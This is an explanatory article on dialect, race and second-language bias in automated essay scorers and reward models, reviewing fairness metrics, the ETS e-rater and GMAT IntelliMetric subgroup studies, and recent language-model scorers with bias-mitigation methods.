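# Essay-scoring disparities and dialect bias in reward models

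## What do essay scorers and reward models do, and what counts as a biased score?

An automated essay scorer is a program that marks essays, usually after its developers have fitted it to marks from human raters. Testing companies and school systems use these programs because paying people to read millions of essays is slow and expensive. A reward model, used to train chatbots and other language models, takes a prompt and a reply and returns a number estimating how much people would prefer that reply. Both predict human judgements, and people do not judge all varieties of English alike.

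Much of this research concerns African American English (AAE), which has its own consistent grammar. In AAE, "she be working" means that she works regularly, while "she working" means that she is working now. Both sentences follow the rules of AAE, so a teacher who treats either as a careless slip is mistaken. Standard English, the variety that schools teach and formal writing calls for, has different rules for expressing the same meanings. A scorer may take marks off for AAE features, depending on how its developers built it. Those deductions count as bias or not depending on what the score was supposed to measure.

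### Building an essay scorer

To build an essay scorer, developers start with essays that human raters have marked against a rubric, a written description of what earns each mark. Software turns each essay into numbers called features, and a statistical model is fitted to find the combination of features that best predicts the raters' marks. In *Building Better Open-Source Tools to Support Fairness in Automated Scoring*, Madnani, Loukina and colleagues (2017) describe the traditional approach at ETS, the American testing organisation where most of them worked, as a linear model with a small number of features that a reviewer can inspect one at a time. For newer scorers, developers often start with a language model, which has already learned the patterns of written English from a large body of text, and adjust it until its output matches the marks.

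The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024) documents one such pipeline from end to end, covering 3.2 million essays from the state's standardised tests. When people score an essay, two raters each mark its ideas from 0 to 3 and its conventions from 0 to 2. The scoring engine measures syntax, grammatical and spelling correctness, text complexity, paragraphing and sentence variation, along with features that track meaning. For each score, the developers fit one model to the first rater's marks and another to the second rater's, then combine the two. They hold back 15% of the marked essays to test the result. The engine's mark was final for about 71% of the essays. The rest went to human raters, some at random and some because the engine had flagged the essay as unusual or its own prediction as doubtful.

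Dialect can affect scores in a system like this through the error count. A grammar checker built for standard English may well count "she working" as an error, and if raters also took marks off for it, the error count will be a useful predictor of their scores when the system is fitted.

To decide whether a scorer is good enough, developers compare its marks with human marks on the essays they held back. The usual statistic is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and which punishes a two-point disagreement four times as heavily as a one-point disagreement. RSMTool's *Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation for an open-source package that Madnani and colleagues introduced, gives it in this form, where M is the machine's mark and H the human one:

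QWK = 2 · Cov(M, H) / [Var(M) + Var(H) + (mean of M − mean of H)²]

The standardized mean difference (SMD) is the average machine mark minus the average human mark, divided by the standard deviation of the human marks. Texas subtracts in the other direction and pools the two standard deviations, so readers need to check which way a published SMD was calculated before deciding whether its sign favors a group. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, list the common thresholds as a QWK of at least 0.70, which corresponds to the model accounting for roughly half the variance in marks, and an SMD below 0.15.

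Current systems easily exceed these thresholds. In the Texas random sample, QWK for essays ranged from 0.81 to 0.92. *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) reports scorers that agreed with human marks better than human raters agreed with each other. But both formulas use only marks, with no separate measure of how good the essay is.

### Building a reward model

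Developers train a reward model on comparisons between replies. An annotator reads a prompt and two replies and picks the better one, and the developers store the prompt, the preferred reply and the rejected one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the choice may also come from an expert, another AI system or an automatic checker. The replies usually come from a language model. In one common method, which *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) analyses, the model writes several replies to the same prompt, a judge picks the best, and the developers pair it with either the worst reply or a randomly chosen one from the rest.

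The developers then fit a model, often a language model with an extra output that produces a single number, so that preferred replies get higher numbers than rejected ones. They usually use the Bradley-Terry model, which depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding ten to every score would leave every predicted choice unchanged. A reward of 2 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another reply's reward, unlike a mark of 2 for conventions, which corresponds to a description in the Texas rubric.

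In the final step, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production system of this type whose reward model started from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Some newer reward models are language models trained further to act as judges and write out their assessments, an approach that *IRPM* (2026) describes as increasingly common. Human preferences can influence these models too, though less directly.

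An essay scorer's errors affect the pupil who wrote the essay, while a reward model's errors shape a language model's behaviour and so affect everyone who uses it. A small but consistent preference in a reward model can matter a good deal, because training repeatedly pushes the language model towards outputs that score higher. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the human choices that reward models learn from as judgements made under particular instructions, in a cultural context and under time pressure, and warns against treating them like the answers in a mathematical data set.

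### Dialect, second language and race

Research on biased scores tends to conflate dialect, second-language status and race. Dialect is a property of the language someone uses, second-language status means that they learned English after another language, and race is a social category. The three overlap in the population, but none is a good proxy for another. Many Black Americans do not speak AAE, and many who do will write a school essay in standard English. Native speakers of AAE are native speakers of English. An AAE speaker and a Russian speaker learning English may both write "she working", but the AAE speaker is following the grammar of their home variety, while the Russian speaker is still learning to include "is", which Russian omits there in the present tense.

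Most data sets record race and second-language status but not dialect, largely because schools already collect the first two. The Texas Tribune reports that Texas public schools classify new pupils as "emergent bilingual" if they say they speak a language other than English, so a scoring contractor can attach that label to an essay at no cost. The Texas Education Agency accordingly checked its engine for female, male, Black, Latino, White, economically disadvantaged and emergent bilingual pupils. A 2025 bill in the Texas Legislature would have required representative training essays from disadvantaged, emergent bilingual and special-education pupils, but it did not list dialect. To record dialect, a linguist or a reliable detector would have to examine the essays themselves, and the result would be a matter of degree that could vary between paragraphs.

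Research data have the same problem. The public essays from a well-known 2012 scoring competition have no demographic fields, so Madnani and colleagues had to invent native-language labels to demonstrate their fairness tool on them. Even when a language field exists, it can be coarse. Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019), in *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*, mention in a footnote that their records do not separate varieties within a language.

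Using race in place of dialect makes a dialect penalty look smaller and harder to identify. Suppose raters take 0.3 marks off any essay with noticeable AAE features, and a third of the Black pupils in a sample write such essays. The group's average falls by only 0.1, and the analyst cannot separate that 0.1 from the effects of unequal schooling. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) notes that some groups are already too small for the standard checks, and the dialect writers within a group are fewer still.

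### When a difference in scores is unfair

Test designers define fairness in terms of the construct, the ability or quality that a score is meant to measure. Madnani and colleagues use a definition in which a test is fair when differences in scores come only from differences in the construct. Variation from any other source is called construct-irrelevant variance. Their examples show that an advantage for one group can be fair. On a test of English comprehension, people whose first language uses the Roman alphabet have an advantage, which is allowable because reading the alphabet is part of comprehending English. An advantage from a sharper computer screen is not allowable, because screen quality is not part of the construct.

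Essay length is only partly a fair basis for a score. Better writers tend to write more, so length predicts human marks, and fluency is a legitimate part of writing ability. But a scorer that mostly counted words would still be unfair.

Dialect is an even harder case, because whether a lower mark is biased depends on the rubric. If the mark is for command of standard written English, a pupil who writes "she working" has shown less of the construct and a lower mark is correct, whether or not that construct should be tested. If the mark is for the quality of the ideas, the same deduction is construct-irrelevant. Texas marks the two separately, but many tests give one overall mark, and their rubrics often leave unclear how large a deduction is allowed. A rater who finds the grammar irritating may also mark down the argument. A list of human rating errors from ETS includes this halo effect, in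 which an impression of one characteristic spreads to the whole essay, and stereotyping, in which a fixed idea about a group affects the judgement of an individual.

### Three gaps and a worked example

Much of the confusion about biased scorers comes from using "bias" for three different quantities. The raw gap is the difference between two groups' average scores from a single scorer, human or machine. The human-machine gap is the average machine score minus the average human score on the same essays, calculated for one group. The rater penalty is the amount human raters take off for dialect when essays are of equal quality as defined by the construct.

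Suppose there are two groups of writers, A and B, and some writers in B use a non-standard dialect. A's essays really are better by 0.2 marks on average. Raters take another 0.3 marks off B's average because of dialect, and the machine scores B 0.2 marks lower than the raters did.

| | Group A | Group B | Raw gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 3.2 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Average human mark | 3.2 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
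| Average machine mark | 3.2 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Machine minus human | 0.0 | −0.2 | |

Of the 0.7 gap in the machine's marks, 0.5 is unfair. The human raters account for 0.3 of that, and the machine adds the other 0.2. Comparing machine marks with human marks reveals only the 0.2, because the 0.3 is in both averages and cancels out in the subtraction. A machine that copied the raters exactly would match their marks for both groups and still unfairly take 0.3 off group B.

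Even the 0.2 can look smaller than it is, because fitting usually makes the machine's overall average match the human one. If the groups are the same size, the machine's scores will then average 0.1 too high for A and 0.1 too low for B. With a standard deviation of one mark, both errors are within the 0.15 limit, although the raw gap between the groups is still 0.7.

The check can also flag an accurate scorer as biased. If a scorer ignored dialect and gave group B its true average of 3.0, its average would be 0.3 higher than the human one. That is twice the usual tolerance, so a reviewer following the rules would flag the scorer for favouring group B. When a machine scores a group higher than people did, it may be too lenient, or it may not have picked up a penalty that the people applied, and the two averages alone are not enough to tell which.

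Adding more raters does not help much. Casabianca and colleagues define an essay's "true score" as the average mark that human raters would be expected to give it, and their preferred statistic measures how well a machine predicts that average. This approach properly accounts for random disagreement between raters, but a deduction that most raters share is still part of the "true" score.

In the Texas results, the average SMD on essays was within 0.04 for every group the agency checked, including Black and emergent bilingual pupils. This is good evidence that the engine added little to any disparity in the human raters' scores, at least for those broad groups, but it isn't evidence about the rater penalty. More generally, *Automated Coding of Communication Data Using ChatGPT* (2025) distinguishes the consistency of machine scores across groups, which the scoring literature often calls fairness,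 from the psychometric question of whether scores mean the same thing for different groups.

Published tables do not always make clear whether they show raw gaps or human-machine gaps. The 2025 study of language-model scorers that beat the human baseline includes a table of subgroup "bias", with figures near −0.6 for English learners and between 0.4 and 0.5 for a group labelled AP, presumably Asian and Pacific Islander pupils. These look more like raw gaps, because human-machine gaps that large would be hard to reconcile with the scorers' close agreement with human marks.

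### Three ways to compare a machine with its raters

The human-machine gap can itself be measured in more than one way, and the choice can reverse the result. Loukina and colleagues start from the error on each answer, the machine's score minus the human score, and ask how much of the variation in that error group membership explains. They define three measures:

- *Overall score accuracy* uses the squared error. It detects whether the machine is less accurate for some groups, in either direction.
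- *Overall score difference* keeps the sign, and so detects whether a group comes out too high or too low on average.
- *Conditional score difference* also keeps the sign but compares people who received the same human score.

They tried these on 26,710 spoken answers from an English proficiency test, with equal numbers of speakers of six native languages. Because the data are speech and the groups are second-language speakers, the results are not direct evidence about dialect in essays, but the statistical lesson still applies. In one simulation, they made an artificial scorer by adding random noise to the human scores, so it could not react to anyone's native language. It still scored German speakers 0.13 standard deviations too low and Japanese speakers 0.11 too high. This happened because the groups differed in ability. Human raters had given the German speakers an average of 3.35 out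 of 4 and the Japanese speakers 2.29, and an imperfect predictor pulls high scores down and low scores up. When the researchers drew a sample with the same distribution of human scores in every group, the differences nearly disappeared.

With a real scoring engine, the measures gave opposite results. Relative to Spanish speakers, German speakers' machine scores were 0.11 too low overall but 0.16 too high among people with equal human scores. Fitting a separate model for each native language removed the overall difference, but it raised the share of variation in error explained by native language from 6.2% to 13.5% when comparing people with equal human scores. RSMTool has since stopped using the older SMD calculation for subgroups because it was so sensitive to the distribution of scores.

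For most purposes the conditional measure comes closest to the ordinary idea of unequal treatment, but it still uses the human score as its standard. In the worked example, a writer from group B with a human mark of 3 has on average written an essay worth 3.3, so matching on human marks treats better essays from B as equal to worse essays from A. Loukina and colleagues acknowledge that their human scores might contain bias "which would then be learnt by the model", but set the possibility aside to keep the analysis simple.

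### From essay scorers to reward models

That possibility is where reward models come in. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Amorim, Cançado and Veloso as showing that essay scorers can inherit the bias of their raters. If so, the long record of essay scoring might serve as a forecast for a younger technology that also learns from human judgements. Spelled out, the inference goes like this:

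1. Human raters give lower marks to writing with dialect features than to equally good writing without them.
2. A scorer fitted to those marks reproduces the deduction, and may add to it.
3. Annotators who choose between replies have the same inclination as raters.
4. So a reward model fitted to their choices will give dialect text lower scores, and a language model trained on those scores will learn to avoid it.

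Step 2 is the most secure because developers build scorers to predict human marks well, though it fails if none of the scorer's features can pick up the dialect. Steps 1 and 3 are claims about people. A human-machine gap of any size cannot support either, because it measures only what the machine added. Step 1 needs evidence that holds quality equal, ideally from parallel texts, which are two versions of a passage with the same meaning, one in standard English and one in a dialect.

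Step 4 has the same problem. Developers commonly test a reward model by counting how many of the annotators' held-out choices it predicts correctly. If annotators picked a reply because it was in standard English, a model that picks the same reply is counted as correct.

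## Did the first commercial essay scorers disagree with human raters about some groups?

They did. The best-documented example is e-rater, which ETS developed in the 1990s and later used on the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), an admissions test for graduate schools. Its average scores were close to those of human raters for most groups, but much higher for essays from mainland China and slightly lower for essays by African American test takers.

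### An early test by native language

By 1999 ETS was running 75 e-rater models, one for each essay question. To build a model, the developers took 270 essays that people had marked, measured about 52 properties of each, and ran a stepwise regression to keep only the properties that helped predict the marks, usually 8 to 12. These often included how closely the vocabulary matched that of highly marked essays, how often words like "would" and "might" appeared, and how many phrases signalled a developing argument. The developers left out essay length because the raters' scoring guide did not mention it. Their list of properties also had no count of grammatical errors.

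Burstein and Chodorow, in *Automated Essay Scoring for Nonnative English Speakers*, tested this version of e-rater on 1,138 essays from the Test of Written English, most of them by native speakers of Arabic, Chinese or Spanish. They concluded that non-standard syntax had not confounded e-rater and that the differences between groups were small in absolute terms. But on one of the two questions, Spanish speakers averaged 4.07 from human raters and 3.69 from e-rater. The 0.38-point gap is about 0.45 standard deviations, far more than ETS would later tolerate.

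The researchers were reassured mainly by the rate of agreement. For the same Spanish speakers, e-rater came within one point of the human mark 93.5% of the time. But Burstein and Chodorow note in a footnote that giving every essay in the study a 4 would have come within one point about 84% of the time. Agreement within one point is such a loose measure that it can easily miss a penalty of a third of a point.

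### How e-rater turns features into a mark

*Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes a redesigned scorer with a small set of features and a single model that could serve every question on a test. *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) lists eleven features for the GRE version. Four count errors or weaknesses in grammar, usage, mechanics and style. Others measure organisation, development, word length, vocabulary sophistication, and the correct use of prepositions and words that usually go together. The last two compare an essay's vocabulary with that of other essays on the same question, and some models omit them.

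The mark is a weighted sum of these features, with weights that come from a regression on human marks:

mark = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₁x₁₁

Each x is a feature and each b is its weight. Because the formula is linear, a feature contributes the same amount regardless of the rest of the essay, and enough strength in one area can always make up for a weakness in another.

Two features had also brought essay length back into the score. Organisation counts the parts of the essay's argument and development measures their average length, so their product is roughly the essay's length. Barkaoui and Woodworth (2023), in *An exploratory study of the construct measured by automated writing scores*, cite research in which length accounted for about 60% of the variance in e-rater's marks.

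### The GRE results

When ETS ran these studies, GRE test takers wrote an "issue" essay, in which they gave an opinion on a general topic, and an "argument" essay, in which they assessed the logic of a short passage. Raters scored each essay from 1 to 6 for overall quality, which included control of standard written English, so some deduction for dialect grammar was consistent with what the test was meant to measure.

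ETS tested whether e-rater could replace one of the two people who read each essay. *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE Issue and Argument* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014) summarises the trial, which used more than 750,000 essays from 2006 and 2007. According to Wendler and Bridgeman, the average difference between machine and human marks was only 0.01 standard deviations on issue essays and 0.02 on argument essays. ETS set a limit of 0.10 for subgroups, which two groups exceeded. Compared with human raters, e-rater scored test takers in China as much as 0.60 standard deviations higher on issue essays and African American test takers as much as 0.18 lower on argument essays.

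In *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (2014), Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali summarise a closer subgroup analysis that they published in 2012. They give the sample as about 3,000 essays from the 113 issue questions and another 3,000 from the 139 argument questions, but it was probably 3,000 per question, which would match the 750,000 essays in the trial. In every gender and ethnic group, e-rater predicted a human rater's mark on issue essays better than a second human rater did. Average human and e-rater marks were nearly identical for most groups. The exception was mainland China, where issue essays averaged 3.74 from e-rater and 3.29 from human raters. On argument essays, African American men and women averaged 3.1 from e-rater and 3.3 from human raters.

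Chinese grammar probably does not explain the 0.45-point gap for mainland China, because e-rater and the human raters nearly agreed about Taiwan, where most people also speak Mandarin. Bridgeman and colleagues suspected that schools in mainland China encouraged students to memorise long stretches of generic, grammatically correct prose, which ETS researchers call shell text. An opening such as "This is a complex question on which thoughtful people have long disagreed" would suit almost any topic. E-rater would credit its length and vocabulary, but human raters are trained to mark down text that does not address the question.

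An earlier ETS experiment had shown that e-rater could be fooled. In 2001 its researchers invited 27 people, including linguists and testing specialists, to write essays that the program would score too high or too low. Of 30 essays meant to score too high, 26 did, and the most effective trick was to repeat the same paragraphs several times. Only 10 of 24 attempts to score too low worked. ETS then added a filter for repetition within an essay, but such a filter won't catch a memorised passage that each writer uses once. ETS later developed software to compare essays by different test takers, and in *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues used a language-processing tool to study shell text in GRE essays.

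The China gap was smaller on argument essays. Bridgeman and colleagues took this as support for their hypothesis, because generic prose is harder to fit into a critique of a particular passage. In the earlier trial, though, the best models for argument essays included the two features that compare an essay's vocabulary with that of other answers to the same question, while the best models for issue essays did not. If the same models produced these marks, the gap could also have been smaller because e-rater was better at detecting irrelevant text in argument essays.

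### What e-rater and the raters did differently

In *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, Ramineni and Williamson (2018) investigated whether e-rater, the human raters or both were responsible for the differences. An earlier version of their work, which Wendler and Bridgeman include, used GRE essays from July 2009 to February 2010, with 1,000 essays for each of 215 questions. The gap for China remained, with human raters giving an average of 2.96 and e-rater 3.41 across 4,005 issue essays.

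Some of this could in principle have been a statistical artefact, because an imperfect predictor pulls low averages up. But human raters gave even lower average scores to essays from Korea (2.81) and Taiwan (2.76), and e-rater's averages for those two were within 0.03 points of the human ones, so something about the essays from mainland China must have mattered. Compared with essays from all test takers, they were longer, used more sophisticated words and had higher organisation scores, but they also had more errors in grammar, usage and mechanics. Essays that mixed polished memorised passages with the writer's own, less fluent sentences would show this pattern, but so would essays by an ambitious learner with a large vocabulary.

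Five expert raters then rescored 403 of the essays on which e-rater and people had disagreed most. Their comments suggested that e-rater penalized language errors too little, gave too much credit for length and sometimes gave too little for content. Ramineni and Williamson attribute much of this to e-rater's use of a weighted sum, whereas people seemed to apply the rubric using conditional rules. For example, a machine might start every essay at 3, add half a point for length and half a point for advanced vocabulary, and subtract half a point for frequent errors. It would give a long essay with advanced vocabulary and frequent errors a 3.5, while a rater who won't go above 3 for any essay with frequent errors would give it a 3.

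This accounts fairly well for the marks for essays from China, but it makes the African American results harder to explain. If AAE grammar had been the main cause, and raters were stricter than e-rater about grammar, e-rater's marks should have been higher than the raters', but they were lower. Statistical shrinkage would also have raised e-rater's marks, at least on issue essays, where this group's human average was below the overall level. Perhaps e-rater undervalued the content of these essays, or perhaps they were shorter than others of similar quality. The averages don't show whether either explanation is right, and they are for a racial group in which an unknown share of writers used any AAE.

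Press accounts of the ETS research have given much larger figures, with e-rater scoring writers from China 1.3 points too high and African Americans 0.81 points too low. These can't be averages for everyone in the two groups. In the 2009–10 data, the gaps on issue essays were 0.45 points for writers from China and 0.07 for African Americans, and the African American gap on argument essays in the 2012 study was about 0.2. The larger figures may come from the essays that researchers picked for rescoring because their marks differed so much. Gaps among those essays are a poor guide to the gap for a typical test taker.

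### Using the machine only as a check

ETS decided not to average e-rater's scores with human ones on the GRE. Instead, it adopted a check-score arrangement, in which a person and e-rater score the essay separately and the final score is, in the words of Ramineni and colleagues, "always based solely on evaluations by human raters". In the version that resulted from the trial, the human score stands if it is within half a point of e-rater's. Otherwise, a second person reads the essay and ETS averages the two human scores, bringing in another reader if they differ by more than a point.

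ETS gave up a little consistency by using e-rater to check human marks instead of averaging the two. In an earlier study of 5,950 people who had taken the GRE twice, a human mark combined with e-rater's was within half a point of the total from the person's other sitting 77.7% of the time, compared with 75.5% for a checked human mark and 72.9% for a single human mark. Checking also cost more, since ETS expected 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays to still need a second reader. But averaging would have raised the score of a typical issue essay from mainland China by more than 0.2 points.

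Attali, Williamson and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, tested the safeguard by deliberately biasing e-rater, as if ETS had trained it on a less able group. Between 5% and 8% more essays needed further human reading, and agreement between the final scores rose. This makes sense, because more essays go to a second person when the machine is less accurate.

The arrangement still leaves a biased scorer some influence, because e-rater's score affects which human marks get a second reading. Suppose an essay deserves a 4 but e-rater gives it a 3. If the first rater also gives it a 3, the low mark stands, while a fair mark of 4 triggers another reading. For a group that e-rater underscores, harsh human marks are therefore less likely to be checked than fair ones. The effect is probably small when the gap between e-rater's scores and human scores for the group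 is small. A penalty that e-rater and the raters share is a bigger problem, because it never triggers a check.

Other tests gave machine scores more weight. Barkaoui and Woodworth note that marks for TOEFL, ETS's English test for people applying to universities abroad, combine human and e-rater scores. Texas's report shows that the automated score was final for most essays there.

### IntelliMetric and the GMAT

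The GMAT, an admissions test for business schools, used a rival program, Vantage Learning's IntelliMetric. A British test taker wrote to ask whether the software penalized essays that were not in American English. Guo (2009), in *Fairness of Automated Essay Scoring of GMAT® AWA*, later compared IntelliMetric's scores for several groups, including speakers of other national varieties of English, second-language writers and African Americans, and concluded that it treated none of them unfairly.

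For each comparison, Guo drew 300 people at random from the group and matched each with someone from a reference group. He used logistic regression to estimate each person's probability of belonging to the group from ten characteristics, including the human essay mark, other test scores, age and education, then paired people whose probabilities were closest. If the pairs were equally good writers, any difference in their machine marks would point to bias in the software. The average differences ranged from 0.01 to 0.05 points on a six-point scale, and none was statistically significant. African American test takers averaged 4.27 from IntelliMetric, and the white test takers matched with them averaged 4.32.

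This is good evidence against a large penalty. Guo chose the sample size to give a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points. Based on the p-value for the African American comparison, the data are consistent with anything from a penalty of about 0.17 points to an advantage of about 0.07. The study would probably have missed a gap like e-rater's 0.07 on issue essays, and the 0.2 gap on argument essays is close to the limit of what it could detect.

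The data set also excluded every essay on which the first two marks had differed by more than a point, because a senior rater had then changed the final mark. That was a reasonable way to isolate IntelliMetric's contribution, but it removed the essays on which the software and a person disagreed most. Guo also assumed that the human marks he matched on were fair, because the raters had extensive training and knew about differences between dialects. Only experiments on the raters can test that assumption.

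For second-language writers, the study's main weakness is that it put speakers of every language other than English into one group, where gains and losses can cancel. If a third of the writers gained 0.45 points from the software and the rest lost 0.2, the average would show a gain of less than 0.02. The e-rater studies show that such cancellation is a realistic concern. The table gives e-rater's average score minus the human average, in points.

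| Writers | Essays | Machine minus human |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish speakers | Test of Written English, two questions | −0.26 and −0.38 |
| Arabic speakers | Test of Written English, two questions | −0.16 and −0.15 |
| Chinese speakers | Test of Written English, two questions | +0.03 and +0.12 |
| Tested in mainland China | GRE issue, 2009–10 | +0.45 |
| Tested in India | GRE issue, 2009–10 | +0.07 |
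| Tested in Korea | GRE issue, 2009–10 | +0.03 |
| Tested in Japan | GRE issue, 2009–10 | −0.02 |
| Tested in Taiwan | GRE issue, 2009–10 | −0.03 |
| African American | GRE issue, 2009–10 | −0.07 |

Results for the same country can differ between tests. The Hechinger Report cites a 2012 study in which e-rater inflated TOEFL marks for test takers from Korea and Taiwan as well as China and Hong Kong. GPT-4o later did the opposite with Asian American writers. The early studies therefore don't show that machines consistently marked second-language writers down. African American test takers, most of whom presumably grew up speaking English, were the group that repeatedly received lower marks across the GRE studies.

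## Do essay scorers built on language models show the same gaps?

Essay scorers built on language models show only some of the same gaps. On American school essays, one such scorer marked Black pupils slightly lower than human raters did, much as e-rater had done with African American test takers. For Asian and second-language writers, the direction of the gap depends on the model, how its developers used it and how researchers measured the gap. None of the studies recorded whether a writer used a dialect, so they can show gaps between racial or language groups but not how dialect features affect scores.

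Developers turn a language model into an essay scorer in two main ways. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further to match human marks, or they can prompt it, which means giving a chatbot the rubric and an essay and asking for a mark. A fine-tuned scorer can learn to penalise whatever its raters penalised. A prompted chatbot has been given few or none of those raters' marks, so any gap has to come from its earlier training or from how it applies the rubric.

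Much of the evidence comes from PERSUADE, a public collection of about 26,000 argumentative essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12. Human raters scored each essay from 1 to 6, and most essays are listed with the writer's race, sex, family income and English-learner status. Several research teams have used these essays, so their results are less independent than they look.

### A small gap for Black pupils

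In *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, Kwako and Ormerod (2024) fine-tuned XLNet, a 2019 language model that can handle long texts, on about 12,400 PERSUADE essays. On another 10,356 essays, the model's agreement with the human marks (QWK) was 0.86, compared with 0.745 between two human raters.

They then compared XLNet's marks for pupils who had received the same human mark, so their results are conditional human-machine gaps. XLNet marked Black pupils 0.07 standard deviations lower than white pupils, and boys 0.06 lower than girls. It marked English learners and poorer pupils 0.10 lower than their classmates, although neither result was statistically significant. Human raters had already given all four groups lower average marks, so XLNet slightly widened the existing differences.

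Part of this widening may come from chance in the human marks. Some essays that received a 4 would have received a 3 from most raters. If a group's essays are weaker on average, more of its 4s will be essays like these, so even a machine that judged quality perfectly would give that group's 4s slightly lower marks. If PERSUADE's final marks are about as reliable as the average of two raters, chance accounts for roughly 15% of their variance. The 0.3-point difference between the human averages for Black and white pupils would then produce a gap of about 0.04 standard deviations between pupils with the same human mark, more than half the gap Kwako and Ormerod found.

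Kwako and Ormerod also tested whether XLNet's internal representation of an essay contained information about its writer. Simple classifiers could usually predict race and sex only weakly from the representation, but they identified English learners quite well on a question about distance learning. Kwako and Ormerod acknowledge that this doesn't show XLNet used the information in scoring.

Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, found almost no gaps on a very different test, a French exam that people take for purposes such as citizenship and immigration to Canada. They trained eight scorers, all built on the French language model CamemBERT, on 27,683 essays from the exam and used the three human-machine measures from Loukina and colleagues. Neither a candidate's sex nor the language they used most in daily life explained a notable share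 of the scorers' errors. Some differences by language appeared among the 791 essays on which two raters disagreed by two levels, but none appeared in a separate set of 961 essays with at least nine raters each.

This is good evidence against large gaps, but the test could easily miss a small one. The researchers describe a gap as a bias only if group membership explains at least 10% of the variation in scoring error. Given the size of these scorers' errors, the average error for two equally large groups could differ by more than 0.4 of a level on the exam's six-level scale before reaching that threshold. A gap the size of XLNet's would explain less than 1% of the variation.

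An average can also hide large errors for a few writers. The French scorers relied heavily on spelling, and they rated some essays A1, the lowest level, that people had placed two levels higher, at B1. One candidate had consistently typed "è" for "e", which a native speaker could easily ignore but the scorer could not. Dialect writing also differs from the standard in regular ways, so it might cause similar scoring errors.

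### Why scarce examples can widen a gap

Bias amplification occurs when a scorer's marks differ more between groups than the human marks it learned from. In *BRIDGE the Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured it on short answers, not essays, from California's eighth-grade science test. Raters mark each answer 0, 1 or 2 for scientific knowledge, so a pupil's English should affect the mark only if it obscures the answer.

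Their measure uses the share of each group that gets the top mark:

bias amplification = (machine's share for other pupils − machine's share for English learners) − (raters' share for other pupils − raters' share for English learners)

Suppose raters give the top mark to 20% of other pupils and 5% of English learners, and the machine gives it to 20.5% and 4.5%. The raw gap between the groups grows from 15 percentage points to 16, so the amplification is one point. The measure therefore subtracts one group's human-machine gap from the other's.

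Training can amplify score gaps because it minimises average error across all examples. English learners wrote about 14% of the science answers, and on a typical question only about 4% of their answers earned the top mark. Top-scoring answers by English learners therefore made up less than 1% of the data, and a model could misjudge most of them with little effect on its average error. The data would also contain many top answers in fluent English, so the model might learn to treat fluency as a sign of scientific knowledge.

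To simulate a question with few marked answers, the researchers fine-tuned BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, on about 1,400 answers to each of five questions. The gap in BERT's scores was wider than the raters' own gap on all five, by an average of 1.2 percentage points, a relative increase of between 3% and 9%.

Their repair, BRIDGE, creates more of the missing examples:

1. Take a top-scoring answer by a pupil who is not an English learner.
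2. Take an answer by an English learner as a sample of style.
3. Ask GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to express the content of the top-scoring answer in the English learner's style.
4. Train a classifier to tell real answers from generated ones, and discard any generated answer that it rates as 60% likely or less to be real.
5. Add 20 of the remaining answers to the training data with the top mark, and train the scorer again.

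BRIDGE's generated answers reduced average amplification from 1.2 points to 0.7 and barely changed overall accuracy, though amplification rose slightly on one question. Adding 20 real top-scoring answers by English learners instead of generated ones reduced the average to 0.9, while duplicating or paraphrasing existing answers did not help. Results varied a lot between training runs, so the apparent advantage of generated answers over real ones may be noise.

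BRIDGE assumes that content and style can be separated, which is plausible for a science answer but much less plausible for an essay marked partly on expression. It also relies on GPT-4o to imitate English learners. The classifier can remove answers that look artificial, but it may miss a convincing stereotype.

### Matching essays across groups

In *Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning*, Fan and Yun (2026), who are at an American high school, tried to change how a scorer represents essays. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, on essays from ASAP 2.0, where most writers are native English speakers, and ELLIPSE, where all are English learners.

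They rescaled all marks to run from 0 to 1 and looked at essays with human marks above 0.8. Relative to those human marks, DeBERTa scored second-language writers 0.103 lower than native speakers, or about half a mark on a scale from 1 to 6. The difference was 0.203 with RoBERTa, another variant of BERT.

A language model represents an essay as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Fan and Yun's method, CL-MEP, moves essays with equal marks closer together, whichever group wrote them:

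1. Choose an essay as the anchor.
2. Find a match, which is an essay from the other group with a human mark within 0.02 of the anchor's.
3. Find a mismatch, which is an essay from either group with a mark more than 0.20 away.
4. Adjust the model until the anchor is closer to the match than to the mismatch.
5. Attach a new scoring layer and train it on the human marks, keeping most of the model fixed.

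In step 4, the model minimises this quantity, where d is the distance between two essays:

loss = max(0, d(anchor, match) − d(anchor, mismatch) + 1)

If the match is 3 units from the anchor and the mismatch is 2.5 units away, the loss is 1.5. The loss is zero once the match is at least one unit closer to the anchor than the mismatch is. Fan and Yun built about 34,000 of these triplets, using both native and second-language essays as anchors. With anchors from only one group, the method worked about half as well.

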